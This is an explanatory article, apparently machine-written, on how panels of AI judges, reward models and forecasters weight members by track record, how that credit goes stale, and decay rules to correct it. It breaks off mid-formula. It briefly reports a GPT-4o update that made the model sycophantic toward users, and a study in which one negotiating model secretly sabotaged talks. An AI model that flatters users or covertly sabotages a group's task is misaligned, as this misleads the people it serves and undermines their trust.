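# Stale credit and time decay in weighting AI judges and forecasters by past performance

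## How panels turn track records into weights

Developers of AI systems often put the same question to several models and combine the answers. The models may be grading another model's output, scoring outputs during training, or forecasting an event. The set of models is a panel, each model in it is a member, and the panel produces one verdict, score or probability. A member's weight is its share of influence on that result. Many panels base weights on track records, the members' scored past outputs, so that models that did well in the past count for more. But developers replace models and the cases change, so a member can keep influence from old successes that no longer predict its performance. That part of its weight is stale credit. The usual remedy is time decay, which is any rule that makes older results count for less than newer ones. How much harm stale credit can do depends first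 on how the panel turns track records into weights.

The most familiar panels are made up of judges, which are language models that grade text, typically by picking the better of two responses. Individual judges have known biases, such as favoring long answers and their own writing. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, call a group of judges an "LLM-as-a-jury". For example, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, tested a pool of seven judges on four benchmarks, using human labels to fit the rule that combines the verdicts.

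In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the outputs of the model in training, and the training algorithm gradually adjusts that model in response (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a panel of five reward models whose scores are rescaled to a common range and combined in several ways, including a simple mean. The model in training receives only the combined reward, so it directly learns the mistakes of a badly weighted panel. The weights in that panel were not based on track records. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of image editing, compared equal weights with weights based on past performance, which increased with each reward model's score from GPT-4, and found that the choice significantly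 affected the results.

The third kind of panel gives probabilities. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fitted weights to the past scores of 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events whose outcomes are unknown when the models answer. In that study, each combination of model version, prompt and information received counts as a separate forecaster.

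### Scoring the record

When a panel member gives plain verdicts, the natural score is accuracy, the share of cases it got right. For a reward model, this usually means the share of test cases in which it scored the better response higher. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of this kind, cautions that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF training, because much depends on the particular training set-up.

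Probabilities need a finer measure. The Brier score of a forecast p is

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The log score, in the form where lower is again better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds. They differ in how hard they punish confident error. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that fails to happen costs 0.64 on the Brier score and 1.61 on the log score. Raise the forecast to 0.99 and the costs become 0.98 and 4.61. At a forecast of exactly 1 the Brier penalty stops at 1, while the log penalty is infinite, which is why people who use the log score usually clip the forecasts first. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the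 Strength of the AI Crowd*, for instance, kept every combined forecast between 0.05 and 0.95.

An average score also depends on the difficulty of the questions. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that the base rate of the events affects the Brier score regardless of the forecaster's skill, so scores are comparable only on the same set of events. In the groups that Peng and colleagues compared, the best single forecaster scored between 0.075 and 0.111 on politics and between 0.210 and 0.247 on finance. If a panel ranked a politics specialist against a finance specialist by raw average, the ranking would mostly reflect their subjects rather than their skill.

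### From log-odds to votes

Suppose that several judges vote yes or no, that each has a known accuracy p, that their errors are independent, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the best possible rule is then a weighted vote with weights

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

The quantity in the brackets is the odds that judge i is right. A yes from a judge with accuracy 0.9 is nine times as probable when the true answer is yes as when it is no. If the judges' votes are independent evidence, the odds in favour of yes are the product of these ratios over all the judges, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A judge with accuracy 0.5 gets weight zero, and one below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

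Take three judges with accuracies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker judges together have 1.70, less than the first judge alone, so the first judge overrules them whenever they side against it, and the panel is right exactly as often as that judge, 90% of the time. A simple majority does worse:

- all three are right in 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44.1% of cases;
- the first judge and exactly one other are right in 0.9 × 0.42 = 37.8%;
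- the two weaker judges are right and the first is wrong in 0.1 × 0.49 = 4.9%.

That adds up to 86.8%. The two rules give different answers in only 13% of cases, when the two weaker judges agree with each other against the first. The first judge is right in just 62% of those cases. The veto is the better rule only while the first judge's accuracy stays above 84.5%, where its odds of being right equal the product of the other two judges' odds.

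### Estimating accuracy from labelled cases

Nobody knows a judge's true accuracy, and putting the observed frequency into the formula causes trouble at once: a judge that got three cases out of three right would receive an infinite weight. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, deals with this by treating the accuracy as uncertain. Each judge starts with every accuracy between 0 and 1 equally likely. If it then gets c of n labelled cases right, the updated belief about its accuracy is a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion, with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1. Averaging over that belief gives the weight

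wᵢ = log((cᵢ + 1) / (nᵢ − cᵢ + 1)).

The judge with three out of three now gets 1.39. One with nine out of ten gets 1.61, and one with 90 out of 100 gets 2.11, close to the 2.20 for a known accuracy of 0.9. A judge with no record gets zero. The formula therefore discounts short records without a separate correction. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) had already derived the general version, which allows any Beta distribution as the starting belief, and proved that no other rule does better if that belief is correct.

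Li's experiment on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs with objectively correct answers, set the weights of 38 judges from their results on a random half of the pairs and had them vote on the other half. A plain majority vote was right on 70.4% of the held-out pairs, and the log-odds vote was right on 73.9%. That 3.5-point gain is modest for a panel whose members differ so much in quality. The counts c and n don't include dates, so a correct verdict from last year adds one to c, the same as a correct verdict from this morning.

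### Inverse-error, exponential and equal weights

Log-odds weights suit votes. Where members give numbers, whether quality scores or probabilities, the combined output is usually a weighted average, and a common choice is to weight each member by the inverse of its past error:

wᵢ = (1/eᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/eⱼ)

with eᵢ the member's mean squared error. If the errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated, these weights give the combined score the smallest possible error variance. Two members with errors of 0.1 and 0.2 get weights of two thirds and one third, and the average then has an error of 0.067, against 0.075 with equal weights. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general form for panels of judges and reward models, in which the inverse of the whole table of error variances and covariances takes the place of the separate inverses. Correlated members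 can then end up with negative weights. For probabilities the simple version is rougher, since part of every Brier score is the unpredictability of the event itself, which all members share.

Exponential weights come from online learning, the theory of making predictions one after another while the results come in:

wᵢ = exp(−η Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−η Lⱼ).

Here Lᵢ is the member's cumulative loss, the sum of its penalties so far, and η is a positive number that sets how sharply the weights react. The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1989, is the version for votes. It multiplies a member's weight by a fixed fraction after each mistake. Because L is a sum, a steady lead in average score produces a larger weight ratio as the record gets longer. Suppose two forecasters have average Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.12, and η is 1. The better one has about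 seven times the weight of the other after 100 questions and about 22,000 times after 500. Inverse-error weights would keep the ratio at 1.2 throughout.

People test all of these methods against equal weights, which give each of n members 1/n. Equal weights need no track record, so no credit can go stale. Qian and colleagues describe simple averaging as the most common way to combine judges, and Hanea and colleagues report the same of human expert panels. However, a broken member gets the same weight as any other, and Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that one corrupted judge can bias a plain average without limit.

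The rules give the three judges above the following weights. The exponential rows use η = 0.1 and a loss of one unit per mistake, with each judge assumed to have made exactly as many mistakes as its accuracy implies.

| Rule | Weight of the 0.9 judge | Weight of each 0.7 judge | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 86.8% |
| Proportional to accuracy | 0.39 | 0.30 | 86.8% |
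| Log-odds | 0.56 | 0.22 | 90% |
| Inverse error rate | 0.60 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Exponential, after 20 cases | 0.43 | 0.29 | 86.8% |
| Exponential, after 100 cases | 0.79 | 0.11 | 90% |

Weighting by accuracy itself, perhaps the most intuitive choice, changes nothing here, because the two weaker judges can still outvote the better one.

Fitted weights outperformed equal weights in a test by Peng and colleagues, who formed 1,121 pairs of forecasters, each excluding the strongest forecaster in its group, and measured how often a pair matched or beat that forecaster. With equal weights, 6.2% of the pairs did so, compared with 28.1% when the weights were fitted to past Brier scores. Some of the difference may come from rescaling, since the fitted weights did not have to add up to one and could raise or lower a pair's forecasts as a whole. For human panels, the evidence for performance weights is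 weaker than its reputation suggests. Hanea and colleagues note that it comes from experts estimating continuous quantities, and that probabilities of events require many more test questions before a score is reliable.

Still, a panel often has too few labels to reliably learn more than one number per member. Seven judges voting yes or no can produce 128 patterns of votes, and a panel could in principle learn a table with the right answer for each. Zhu and colleagues compared such tables with simpler rules that score or weight each judge. The simpler rules had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

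### What the rules assume

The log-odds rule is optimal only if the judges' errors are independent, and language models tend to fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) r).

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a language-inference test, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, established reweighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Afrin and Shihab show that reweighting helps so little because averaging doesn't reduce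 an error that all members share. Such an error also causes no disagreement, so it can't be detected from the members' scores.

Correlation also makes the panel's confidence less reliable. In Li's JudgeBench test, the log-odds vote was more accurate than the majority vote, but its log score was more than twice as bad (1.23 against 0.57), as expected from a rule that counts shared evidence several times. Correlation also makes a member's own accuracy a poor guide to its value to the panel. Among the five forecasters that Aitchison and colleagues combined, Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but leaving it out hurt the best team's performance more than leaving out any other member, because its forecasts were the least similar to the others'.

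A further assumption is that the accuracies are known, but they are estimates, and noisy ones when records are short. Every formula above also assumes that accuracies stay the same over time, and the experiments that favour fitted weights largely build in that assumption. Peng and colleagues used forecasts from rounds between July 2024 and June 2026, and randomly split each group's questions into one half for fitting the weights and one for testing them. Li also split the labelled cases at random. In a random split, both halves come from the same period and the same mix of cases, so the experiments don't test how well weights fitted on earlier cases work on later ones, which is how a panel in use applies them.

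## What makes a track record go stale

An exact definition of stale credit starts from the weighting rule. Write w(a) for the weight that the rule gives a member when the accuracies of all the members are a. The error in the member's current weight then splits into two parts:

w(observed) − w(now) = [w(observed) − w(then)] + [w(then) − w(now)]

"Observed" is the scores on record. "Then" is the accuracy each member would have had on later cases if the conditions of the record had lasted, and "now" is its accuracy on the cases that are arriving. The left-hand bracket is luck, and the right-hand bracket is stale credit.

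Suppose the strongest of the three judges in the earlier example drops from an accuracy of 0.9 to 0.6, while the other two stay at 0.7. The log-odds rule gave it 56% of the influence based on its old accuracy. Using its current accuracy, the rule would give it 19%, so 37 percentage points of its weight are stale credit. Stale credit can also be negative, when a member has become better than its record.

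### Old credit and stale credit

Age doesn't appear in this definition, and old results are often good predictors. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares several ways of predicting people's performance in a forecasting tournament. The best predictor was accuracy in the previous season, which had an average correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the current one. Part of that correlation probably reflects steady habits rather than judgment, since the score also rewarded people for answering more questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) reports that the top 500 forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open stayed ahead of the bottom 500 over the years, though the ranking itself would create some of that gap if it used scores from those same years. If skill is this stable, a result from ten years ago can deserve nearly as much weight as one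 from last month.

A model's recent results can be a worse guide than its older ones if its developer has since reversed an update. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began to withdraw the update three days later and went back to an earlier version. If a panel had used this model as a judge throughout, time decay in early May would have given more weight to its verdicts from the last days of April than to those from the middle of the month, even though the later verdicts came from the withdrawn version and the earlier ones from the version back in use.

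Credit goes stale for five reasons: the member changed, the other members improved, the cases changed, the mix of cases changed, or the member never earned the credit because the answers had leaked. These problems need different remedies, and time decay suits only some of them.

### Changes in the members

A model can change when its developer releases a new version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) both report shifts in how severely judges grade after an update. But a panel member can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded several Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how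 Anthropic spread the load, and the same users tended to be sent to those servers repeatedly. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, and the company found early complaints hard to tell from normal variation, so a panel with only a few dozen scored verdicts a week would probably have missed it too.

Changes to the software around a model can have the same effect. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company withdrew the instruction after four days. Developers who called the models directly were unaffected, so a panel that used a Claude model through Claude Code that week could have had different results from one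 that called the same model directly.

Such changes are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 online model services every hour for more than four months, checking for shifts in the probabilities the models gave to a single word or word fragment. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Almost all involved open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. A shift in probabilities doesn't necessarily make a judge less accurate, so these changes could have caused stale credit but aren't proof of it.

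A member can also deserve less weight without getting worse, because weight is a share and the others may have improved. The benchmark described in *ForecastBench* (2024) includes forecasts by 500 members of the public, all from a single round in July 2024. Their median forecast initially ranked second, behind the superforecasters, who were chosen for outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a year later it ranked 22nd, behind many language models. The public's forecasts can't have deteriorated, because nobody had collected new ones. The fall in rank somewhat exaggerates the change, since the list included more models by then and the organisers had begun to adjust scores for question difficulty.

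The superforecasters' own place on that list is now disputed. In July 2026 several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison measures improving machines against people's performance in 2024. The objection has some merit, since an old record can understate a person's current skill as well as overstate it, and the institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. However, a competition that collects new human forecasts every season also suggests parity. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter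 of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

In the three-judge panel, letting the strongest judge overrule the other two stops being useful once each of those two is more than 75% accurate. If their accuracy rises from 70% to 85% and the panel keeps its old weights, it still follows the strongest judge every time and is right in 90% of cases. A simple majority would be right in 95.2%.

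### Changes in the cases

A panel member's track record can go stale even if the member doesn't change, because its old results may not predict how well it handles new kinds of cases. By 2025 the best reward models scored close to the maximum on RewardBench, then a popular test. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that the top reward model got only 64.3% of the pairs right on JudgeBench, where guessing would get 50%. If a panel weighted reward models by their RewardBench results, its weights would reflect differences that hardly mattered on cases like those in JudgeBench.

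Specialists in data streams separate two versions of this problem. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses "covariate shift" for when the mix of cases changes but the right answer for any given case stays the same, and "concept shift" for when the link between a case's features and its right answer changes. Concept shift may show few outward signs, as in an example from *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015). A factory makes two products in equal numbers, and a tenth of each are defective. It then halves the defect rate of one product. A forecaster who still gives that product a 10% chance of a defect is now forecasting twice the true rate, though neither the forecaster nor the mix of products has changed.

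The mix of cases can change too, and this is easy to overlook because the judge treats every kind of case just as before. Consider a judge that accepts 95% of good answers and rejects 60% of bad ones. Statisticians call these two rates its sensitivity and specificity. If g is the share of answers that are good,

accuracy = 0.95 g + 0.60 (1 − g).

The judge is right in 89.8% of cases when 85% of the answers are good, but in only 77.5% when half are good. Its accuracy drops by 12 points, even though its behavior hasn't changed, because more of the answers are bad and it judges those less accurately.

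Real judges can be even more lopsided. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked fine because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On that mix, a hypothetical judge that accepted 96% of valid items and rejected 25% of invalid ones would be right in 90.7% of cases, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83.8% of the valid items and rejected 53.5% of the invalid ones, for an accuracy of 81.5% on the same mix. With equal numbers of valid and invalid items, Gemini would be right in 68.7% of cases and the hypothetical judge in 60.5%. Gemini is the more accurate of the two when fewer than 70% of items are valid, so a panel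 that weighted them by past accuracy could rank them wrongly after the mix changed, even if both judges stayed the same.

The mix of cases will probably change over time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that labelled cases are expensive, so developers collect them in advance and reuse the same set, while new cases arrive in batches that can each have a different share of correct answers. Developers may also choose labelled cases to study a judge's mistakes, which makes those cases atypical from the start.

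The remedy is to record the judge's accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases separately. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the measure of the same name, which averages the two rates. The average equals the accuracy the judge would have on an even mix of the two kinds of case.

 For the judge above it is 77.5%, whatever cases happen to arrive.

Separate rates for good and bad answers also give better weights. This judge accepts 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, so a good answer is only 2.4 times as likely as a bad one to be accepted. It rejects 60% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, so a bad answer is 12 times as likely as a good one to be rejected. Neither ratio depends on the mix of good and bad answers. The panel should therefore give the judge's rejections much more weight than its acceptances, whereas its overall accuracy of 89.8% would imply the same odds of almost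 nine to one for both.

The panel can even follow the mix without new labels. Lee and colleagues estimate the share of good answers as

(acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge's acceptance rate falls from 86.8% to 67.5%, the formula estimates that the share of good answers fell from 85% to 50%. In their simulations, this estimate stayed unbiased when the labelled and new cases had different mixes of good and bad answers, while three other corrections did not. The estimate assumes that the judge's acceptance rates for good answers and for bad answers each stay constant. Jain and colleagues call that a strong assumption, and a judge swayed by length or style will violate it when the bad answers become longer or more polished.

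### Leaks and luck

Some credit is undeserved from the start. If a model has seen the test cases and their answers in training, its score partly measures memory. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a small model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. Across those benchmarks, the first copy averaged 42.5% and the second 53.3%. Forecasters can gain the same advantage when they answer questions about events that are already over.

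Time decay doesn't correct for leaked results, since they may be the newest ones on record. The panel has to find and delete them, which is hard. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) puts the contaminated share of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, at 13.8% of questions, and reports that rewording questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 points on average. Yet overlap between training and test data is, by itself, weak evidence that a score is inflated. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 training prompts might have overlapped with RewardBench, and that its reward models scored higher after being retrained without the overlap.

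Luck alone can also make a judge's later results worse than its record suggested. Suppose 20 judges all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each judges 50 labelled cases. The best of them will typically get about 45 right. It looks like a 90% judge, but on the next 50 cases it will most likely get about 40. This is regression to the mean. The top scorer has usually had good luck as well as skill, and the luck doesn't carry over to new cases.

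Forecasting scores are especially noisy. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) considers a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off, competing against one who knows the true probabilities. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. MacKay, a mathematician, won his department's first World Cup forecasting tournament in 2010 and did much worse once his colleagues started to use football statistics. His decline is not clear evidence that they improved, because his win was probably luck. He won by 0.002 on the Brier score, a tenth of the margin he considers convincing.

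The cure for luck is shrinkage, which moves each member's score towards the average of the group:

estimate = group average + F × (score − group average).

F is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) uses it to place an activity between pure luck and pure skill. If the judges' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, F is about 0.44 after 50 cases, and a judge who scores 90% has an estimated true accuracy of 84%. After 500 cases, F is about 0.89 and the estimate is 89%. Time decay would increase the chance error in the scores. If the panel ignored the older half of a 50-case record, the typical chance error in a judge's score would rise from 5.7 points to 8.

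Longer histories help to separate luck from drift. If skill is stable and scores are merely noisy, this year's scores should correlate about as well with those from five years ago as with last year's. If the correlation weakens as the gap grows, members are changing. The correlation of 0.70 between neighbouring seasons isn't enough on its own to distinguish the two, because either luck or drift could explain why it is below 1.

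Developers can also test judges and reward models by repeating the old cases and by trying fresh cases of the same kind and in the same mix. The table gives the result to expect from each test, compared with the original record.

| What happened | Old cases again | Fresh cases of the old kind | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member got worse | Lower | Lower | Discount or drop results from before the change |
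| Other members improved | Same, but others score higher | Same, but others score higher | Discount older results for all members |
| The cases changed | Same | Same | Discount old cases, or keep a record for each kind |
| The mix changed | Same | Same | Record sensitivity and specificity separately |
| The answers leaked | Same | Lower | Delete the leaked cases |
| The member had been lucky | Same | Lower | Shrink towards the group average |

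Leaks and luck produce similar results in both tests. But over 2,000 cases, luck will rarely move the score of a judge with 80% accuracy by more than about 2 points, so a larger drop on fresh cases needs another explanation.

### What a stale weight costs

Return to the three judges, and let the strongest fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while its weight stays where it was. It still overrules the other two whenever they disagree with it, so the panel is right 60% of the time. A simple majority would be right in 74.2% of cases:

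- all three are right in 0.6 × 0.49 = 29.4%;
- the fallen judge and exactly one other are right in 0.6 × 0.42 = 25.2%;
- the other two are right and the fallen judge is wrong in 0.4 × 0.49 = 19.6%.

Weighting gained 3.2 points over a simple majority while the track record was accurate, but it now loses 14.2 points. If the panel spent more than about 18% of its time in the stale condition, a simple majority would have done better overall. The loss is much bigger than the gain because the judge with the most weight now overrules the other two more often and is usually wrong when it does. It used to overrule them in 13% of cases and was right in 62% of those, whereas it now does so in 25% of cases and is right in only 22% of them.

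New results will eventually correct the weight, provided that the panel keeps scoring its members. The veto lasts until the judge's recorded accuracy falls below 84.5%. With n cases on record at 90% and new ones coming in at 60%, that takes

n × (0.90 − 0.845) / (0.845 − 0.60) ≈ 0.225 n

further cases. A judge with an undiscounted record of 200 cases therefore keeps its veto for about 45 more, and one with 2,000 cases for about 450. The longer record corrects more slowly because each new result is a smaller part of the average. One mistake lowers a 90% record by 0.45 percentage points after 200 cases, but by only 0.045 points after 2,000.

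During those 45 cases the panel makes about 6.4 more mistakes than a simple majority would, which is exactly the number the veto would have prevented over the 200 cases on record. With 2,000 cases, both numbers are 64. They match however far the judge falls below 84.5%, because a smaller drop causes fewer extra mistakes per case but takes proportionately longer to show up in the average. With an undiscounted record, the judge therefore loses the veto only after the panel has lost everything it could have gained from the veto.

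Exponential weights can adapt even more slowly. With η = 0.1, the strongest judge keeps its veto as long as it has made at least seven fewer mistakes than each of the others. After 200 cases its lead is 40 mistakes, and at its new accuracy that lead shrinks by only one mistake every ten cases. The veto therefore lasts for about 330 more cases, during which the panel makes about 47 extra mistakes.

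## Ways of discounting old results

When a judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, time decay makes the judge lose its veto sooner. How much this helps depends on the shape of the decay, whether it shrinks the stored results or the weight computed from them, and the unit in which time is measured.

### Exponential discounting

The most common rule in online learning, according to Berrisch and Ziel (2021), in *CRPS Learning*, is exponential discounting. Each time a new result x arrives (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the panel multiplies its running totals by a discount factor λ before adding to them:

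S ← λS + x, N ← λN + 1

The discounted accuracy is S/N, and a result that is k cases old counts λᵏ times as much as a new one. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, a method for rating online traders, call λ a forgetting factor. At λ = 1 every result keeps its full weight, and at λ = 0 only the latest one counts. They also point out the practical advantage that the panel can keep only the totals and throw away the individual results.

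Two conversions make a discount factor easier to interpret:

half-life = ln 2 / (−ln λ)

effective memory = 1 / (1 − λ)

The effective memory is the limit that N approaches as the record grows, so a long record counts for about as much as that many new results. The half-life is roughly 0.7 times the effective memory.

| Discount factor | Half-life (cases) | Effective memory (cases) | Weight of a result 100 cases old |
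|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 0.006 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

The effective memory also limits how certain a panel can become. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, prove that the total evidence levels off however long the record grows. At a factor of 0.9, a judge with thousands of scored verdicts never has more than ten cases' worth of evidence. (They put the figure at eight, but their formula gives ten.) They also show that a single result changes the prediction more when the factor is low. After five successes, a record without decay predicts another success with a probability of 0.86, and one failure lowers that to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, the same failure lowers the prediction from 0.75 to just under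 0.5.

Discounting old results needs extra care with exponential weights, because they depend on total loss rather than average loss. The two forecasters with Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.12 had a weight ratio of 22,000 after 500 questions. With λ = 0.98, their discounted losses never differ by more than 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the ratio levels off at 2.7. With the same λ, the strongest of the three judges has a lead that levels off at ten mistakes, and after its decline it keeps its veto for about 11 cases instead of 330. But with an effective memory below about 35 cases, its lead would never reach the seven mistakes needed for a veto, even while it deserved one. A panel that adds decay to exponential weights should therefore also raise η, or it will drift towards equal weights for reasons unrelated to stale credit. More elaborate versions keep running totals of how much the losses vary, and Berrisch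 and Ziel advise discounting those as well.

Their simulation suggests that the benefit can be modest. In it, two forecasters never change, but the quantity they forecast drifts, so the best weights drift too. Discounting lowered the average loss over 1,000 runs from 0.2953 to 0.2930, a drop of less than 1%.

### Windows, slower decay and resets

A rolling window counts the last m results equally and ignores earlier ones. A 50-case window and a discount factor of 0.98 both give each new result a 2% weight in the estimate, so they react at the same speed at first. On average, the declined judge loses its veto after about 9 cases with the window and about 10 with the discount factor. Either way, the panel makes only one or two more mistakes than a simple majority would, compared with 6.4 or 64 more without decay.

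The two rules differ later on. After 50 cases, the window contains only results from after the decline and shows an accuracy of 60%, while the discounted average still shows 71%. But the window is noisier. If the judge had stayed at 90%, its score under the window would have about a one-in-eight chance at any given time of being below the 84.5% it needs for the veto. With the discount factor, that chance is roughly one in 20, because the average still draws on older results. The window's estimate also depends on which result drops out. A correct verdict today raises the score by two points if the judge was wrong 50 cases ago, but leaves it unchanged if the judge was right.

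Polynomial decay forgets more slowly. A result that is k cases old has the weight

(k + 1)⁻ᵃ

where a is a positive number. With a = 0.5, a result counts half as much after 3 cases, a tenth as much after 99 and a hundredth as much after 9,999. There is no fixed half-life, since each further halving takes longer than the last. The total evidence also keeps growing, whereas under exponential discounting it levels off. Berrisch and Ziel note that polynomial discounts can preserve the long-run guarantees of online learning, which exponential discounts lose by decaying too fast. In exchange, long records remain slower to correct than short ones, and the panel has to store every result.

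A full reset deletes everything before a chosen moment, such as the release of a new version of the member. It removes stale credit at once, but it requires knowing when to reset, and the new record is very noisy at first. Under the log-odds rule, a judge without a record has no weight, yet five correct verdicts in a row would let it outvote two judges with 70% accuracy together. A judge whose true accuracy is 60% has an 8% chance of such a start. A milder version multiplies the old counts once by a small number, perhaps 0.1, and uses the reduced counts as a starting point.

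The table shows how long the declined judge keeps its veto under each rule, using log-odds weights.

| Rule | Weight of a result k cases old | Veto lasts, with 200 cases on record | Veto lasts, with 2,000 cases on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 1 | 45 cases | 450 cases |
| Exponential, λ = 0.98 | 0.98ᵏ | 10 | 10 |
| 50-case window | 1 for the last 50 results, 0 for the rest | 9 | 9 |
| Polynomial, a = 0.5 | 1/√(k + 1) | 10 | 80 |
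| Reset at the moment of decline | 1 since the reset, 0 before | 0 | 0 |

### Evidence, estimate or weight

All of these rules discount the evidence (the counts of right and wrong verdicts). This is enough to change a member's weight while new results keep arriving, but if the member stops giving verdicts, it may not reduce their influence at all.

A judge with 90 right and 10 wrong verdicts gets a weight of log(91/11) = 2.11 under the log-odds rule, which adds one to each count as a starting belief. If the judge then stops working and the starting belief stays fixed, as in Jøsang and Ismail's system, the weight falls to log(10/2) = 1.61 when both counts have shrunk to a tenth of their size, and to 0.55 when they have shrunk to a hundredth. If the panel discounts the starting belief along with the counts, the ratio stays at 91 to 11 and the weight stays at 2.11. The estimated accuracy remains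 89%, and only the uncertainty around it grows.

When decay is fast, a fixed starting belief keeps every estimate near 50%. With a discount factor of 0.5, the evidence never carries more weight than two new cases, so even a perfect record gives an estimated accuracy of at most 75%. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, combined a forgetting factor with a fixed starting belief in trust records for language models. The models negotiated repeatedly in groups of five, and one of the five was secretly trying to make the talks fail. The records reliably identified the saboteur, but they helped the other models reach agreement only when the instructions explained how to use the scores.

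A panel can account for growing uncertainty by basing the weight on a cautious estimate. Cairn, a service on which AI agents rate tools, data sources and other agents, does this. It first discounts the evidence, then moves the score closer to 0.5 when little evidence is left (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*). By the paper's formulas, a tool with ten full-weight perfect ratings scores 0.82. The score falls to 0.72 after three days without a rating and to 0.63 after six.

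Decay can also act directly on the estimate:

estimate now = 0.5 + (last estimate − 0.5) × 2^(−t/h)

where t is the time since the last estimate and h is the half-life. A silent judge at 90% goes to 70% after one half-life and 60% after two. Its log-odds weight falls even faster, from 2.20 to 0.85 and then 0.41. However, 50% is a strange target for a panel of good judges, since a judge that has been idle for two months probably hasn't become a coin-flipper. The group average, which shrinkage also uses, would be a better one. Pulling estimates towards 50% also forgives bad judges, whose estimates rise without any new evidence.

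Decay can even skip the record and act on the weight. Berrisch and Ziel describe a "fixed share" rule that moves each of n members' weights towards equality:

w ← (1 − φ)w + φ/n

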